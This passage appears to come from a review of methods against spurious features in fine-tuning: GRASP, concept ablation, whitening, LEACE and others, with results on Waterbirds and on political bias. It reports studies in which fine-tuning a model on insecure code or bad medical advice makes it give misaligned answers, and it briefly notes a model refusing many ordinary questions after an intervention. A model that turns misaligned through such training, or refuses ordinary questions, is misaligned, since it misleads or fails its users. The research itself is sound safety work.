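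In that case, the algorithm still removes the strongest direction, which could be the most important part of the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues found a clear gap between the strongest direction and the rest in all their experiments, as their assumptions predict. But a task with one dominant direction would also produce a gap, so someone should still check what the direction does.

This table gives the results for a model with 32 billion parameters trained on insecure code. The training task is to write such code, so a high score in the last column means that the model learned it:

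| Method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code on new requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, two passes through the data | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

These rates exclude incoherent answers. When all answers are counted, 59.1% were misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning and still none after GRASP. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues instead blocked a direction derived from labelled answers, misalignment was 0.6% after one pass but 3.3% after two, so the model seems to have learned another way to represent the persona.

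In a much smaller model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misalignment from 2.7% to 0.5% without weakening the trained behaviour. Removing the direction after training reduced misalignment to 0.3%, but the model then refused to answer 65 of 800 questions and largely lost the trained behaviour.

### Do pretraining biases survive fine-tuning?

Two results from 2022 seem to conflict. In *When Does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues found that biases of pretrained image models can persist even when the fine-tuning data don't contain them. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues found that reducing a language model's bias before fine-tuning did little to make the resulting classifiers fairer. Biases in the fine-tuning data better explained the classifiers' unfairness.

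Fine-tuning corrects a model's reliance on a spurious feature only if that reliance increases the loss on the fine-tuning examples. In Palepu and Beam's supervised X-ray network, for example, the reliance on printed symbols survived fine-tuning on X-rays without those symbols. When the fine-tuning data do contain the spurious feature, its correlation with the labels can matter more than the starting weights. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned the same ImageNet network on three versions of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when the backgrounds were balanced, 73.8% when 95% of the birds were on their usual background, and 38.4% when all of them were.

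More recent experiments fit this account. Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a self-supervised DINO encoder on Waterbirds for 120 epochs, and whitening its vectors still improved performance on the worst group. This suggests that the linear probe had a harmful bias towards some directions even after long fine-tuning. The experiment can't show whether the bias came from pretraining, because the correlation between labels and backgrounds in the fine-tuning data could also have caused it.

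Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured a bias that fine-tuning itself introduced. They trained a small chat model on financial advice from Reddit, with 70% of the documents leaning politically right and the rest neutral. After ordinary fine-tuning, the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP, it rose only to 0.397. The quality of the model's financial advice, rated on a five-point scale, fell from 1.69 to 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.99 with GRASP.

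### Matching the remedy to the fault

The right correction depends on whether the core feature is outweighed, entangled or absent, and on which labels are available. Several of these methods can be combined, for example by whitening the vectors before retraining the last layer.

| Remedy | Fault it can repair | Labels or knowledge needed | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | Outweighed core feature | Class and group labels for a small balanced set | Absent features; groups missing from the list |
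| Whitening | Outweighed core feature | Class labels, including some rare examples | Strong core features; noisy core features; too few examples to estimate the variances |
| MARLA | Outweighed core feature | Class labels for a held-out set | Errors with unrelated causes; no rare examples in the held-out set |
| Li and colleagues' transformation | Outweighed core feature | Class labels | Weak spurious features; bird and background spread over the same coordinates |
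| LEACE | Outweighed core feature, even if the two directions partly overlap | Labels for the spurious feature, preferably in balanced groups | Parallel directions; correlated data; nonlinear classifiers |
| SHIFT | Outweighed core feature | A person's judgement of each internal feature | Features that the autoencoder misses or mixes |
| Probe first, then fine-tune | None, but protects good features from distortion | Class labels | Preserves a shortcut that the probe has learned |
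| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Shortcut that fine-tuning would add | Directions for the unwanted concept | Blocks legitimate uses of the concept |
| GRASP | Shortcut that fine-tuning would add | None, but someone should check the direction | Removes part of the task if the strongest change isn't spurious |
| Full fine-tuning on balanced data | Absent or entangled core feature | Many class and group labels | Too few rare examples; shortcuts that never appear in the data |
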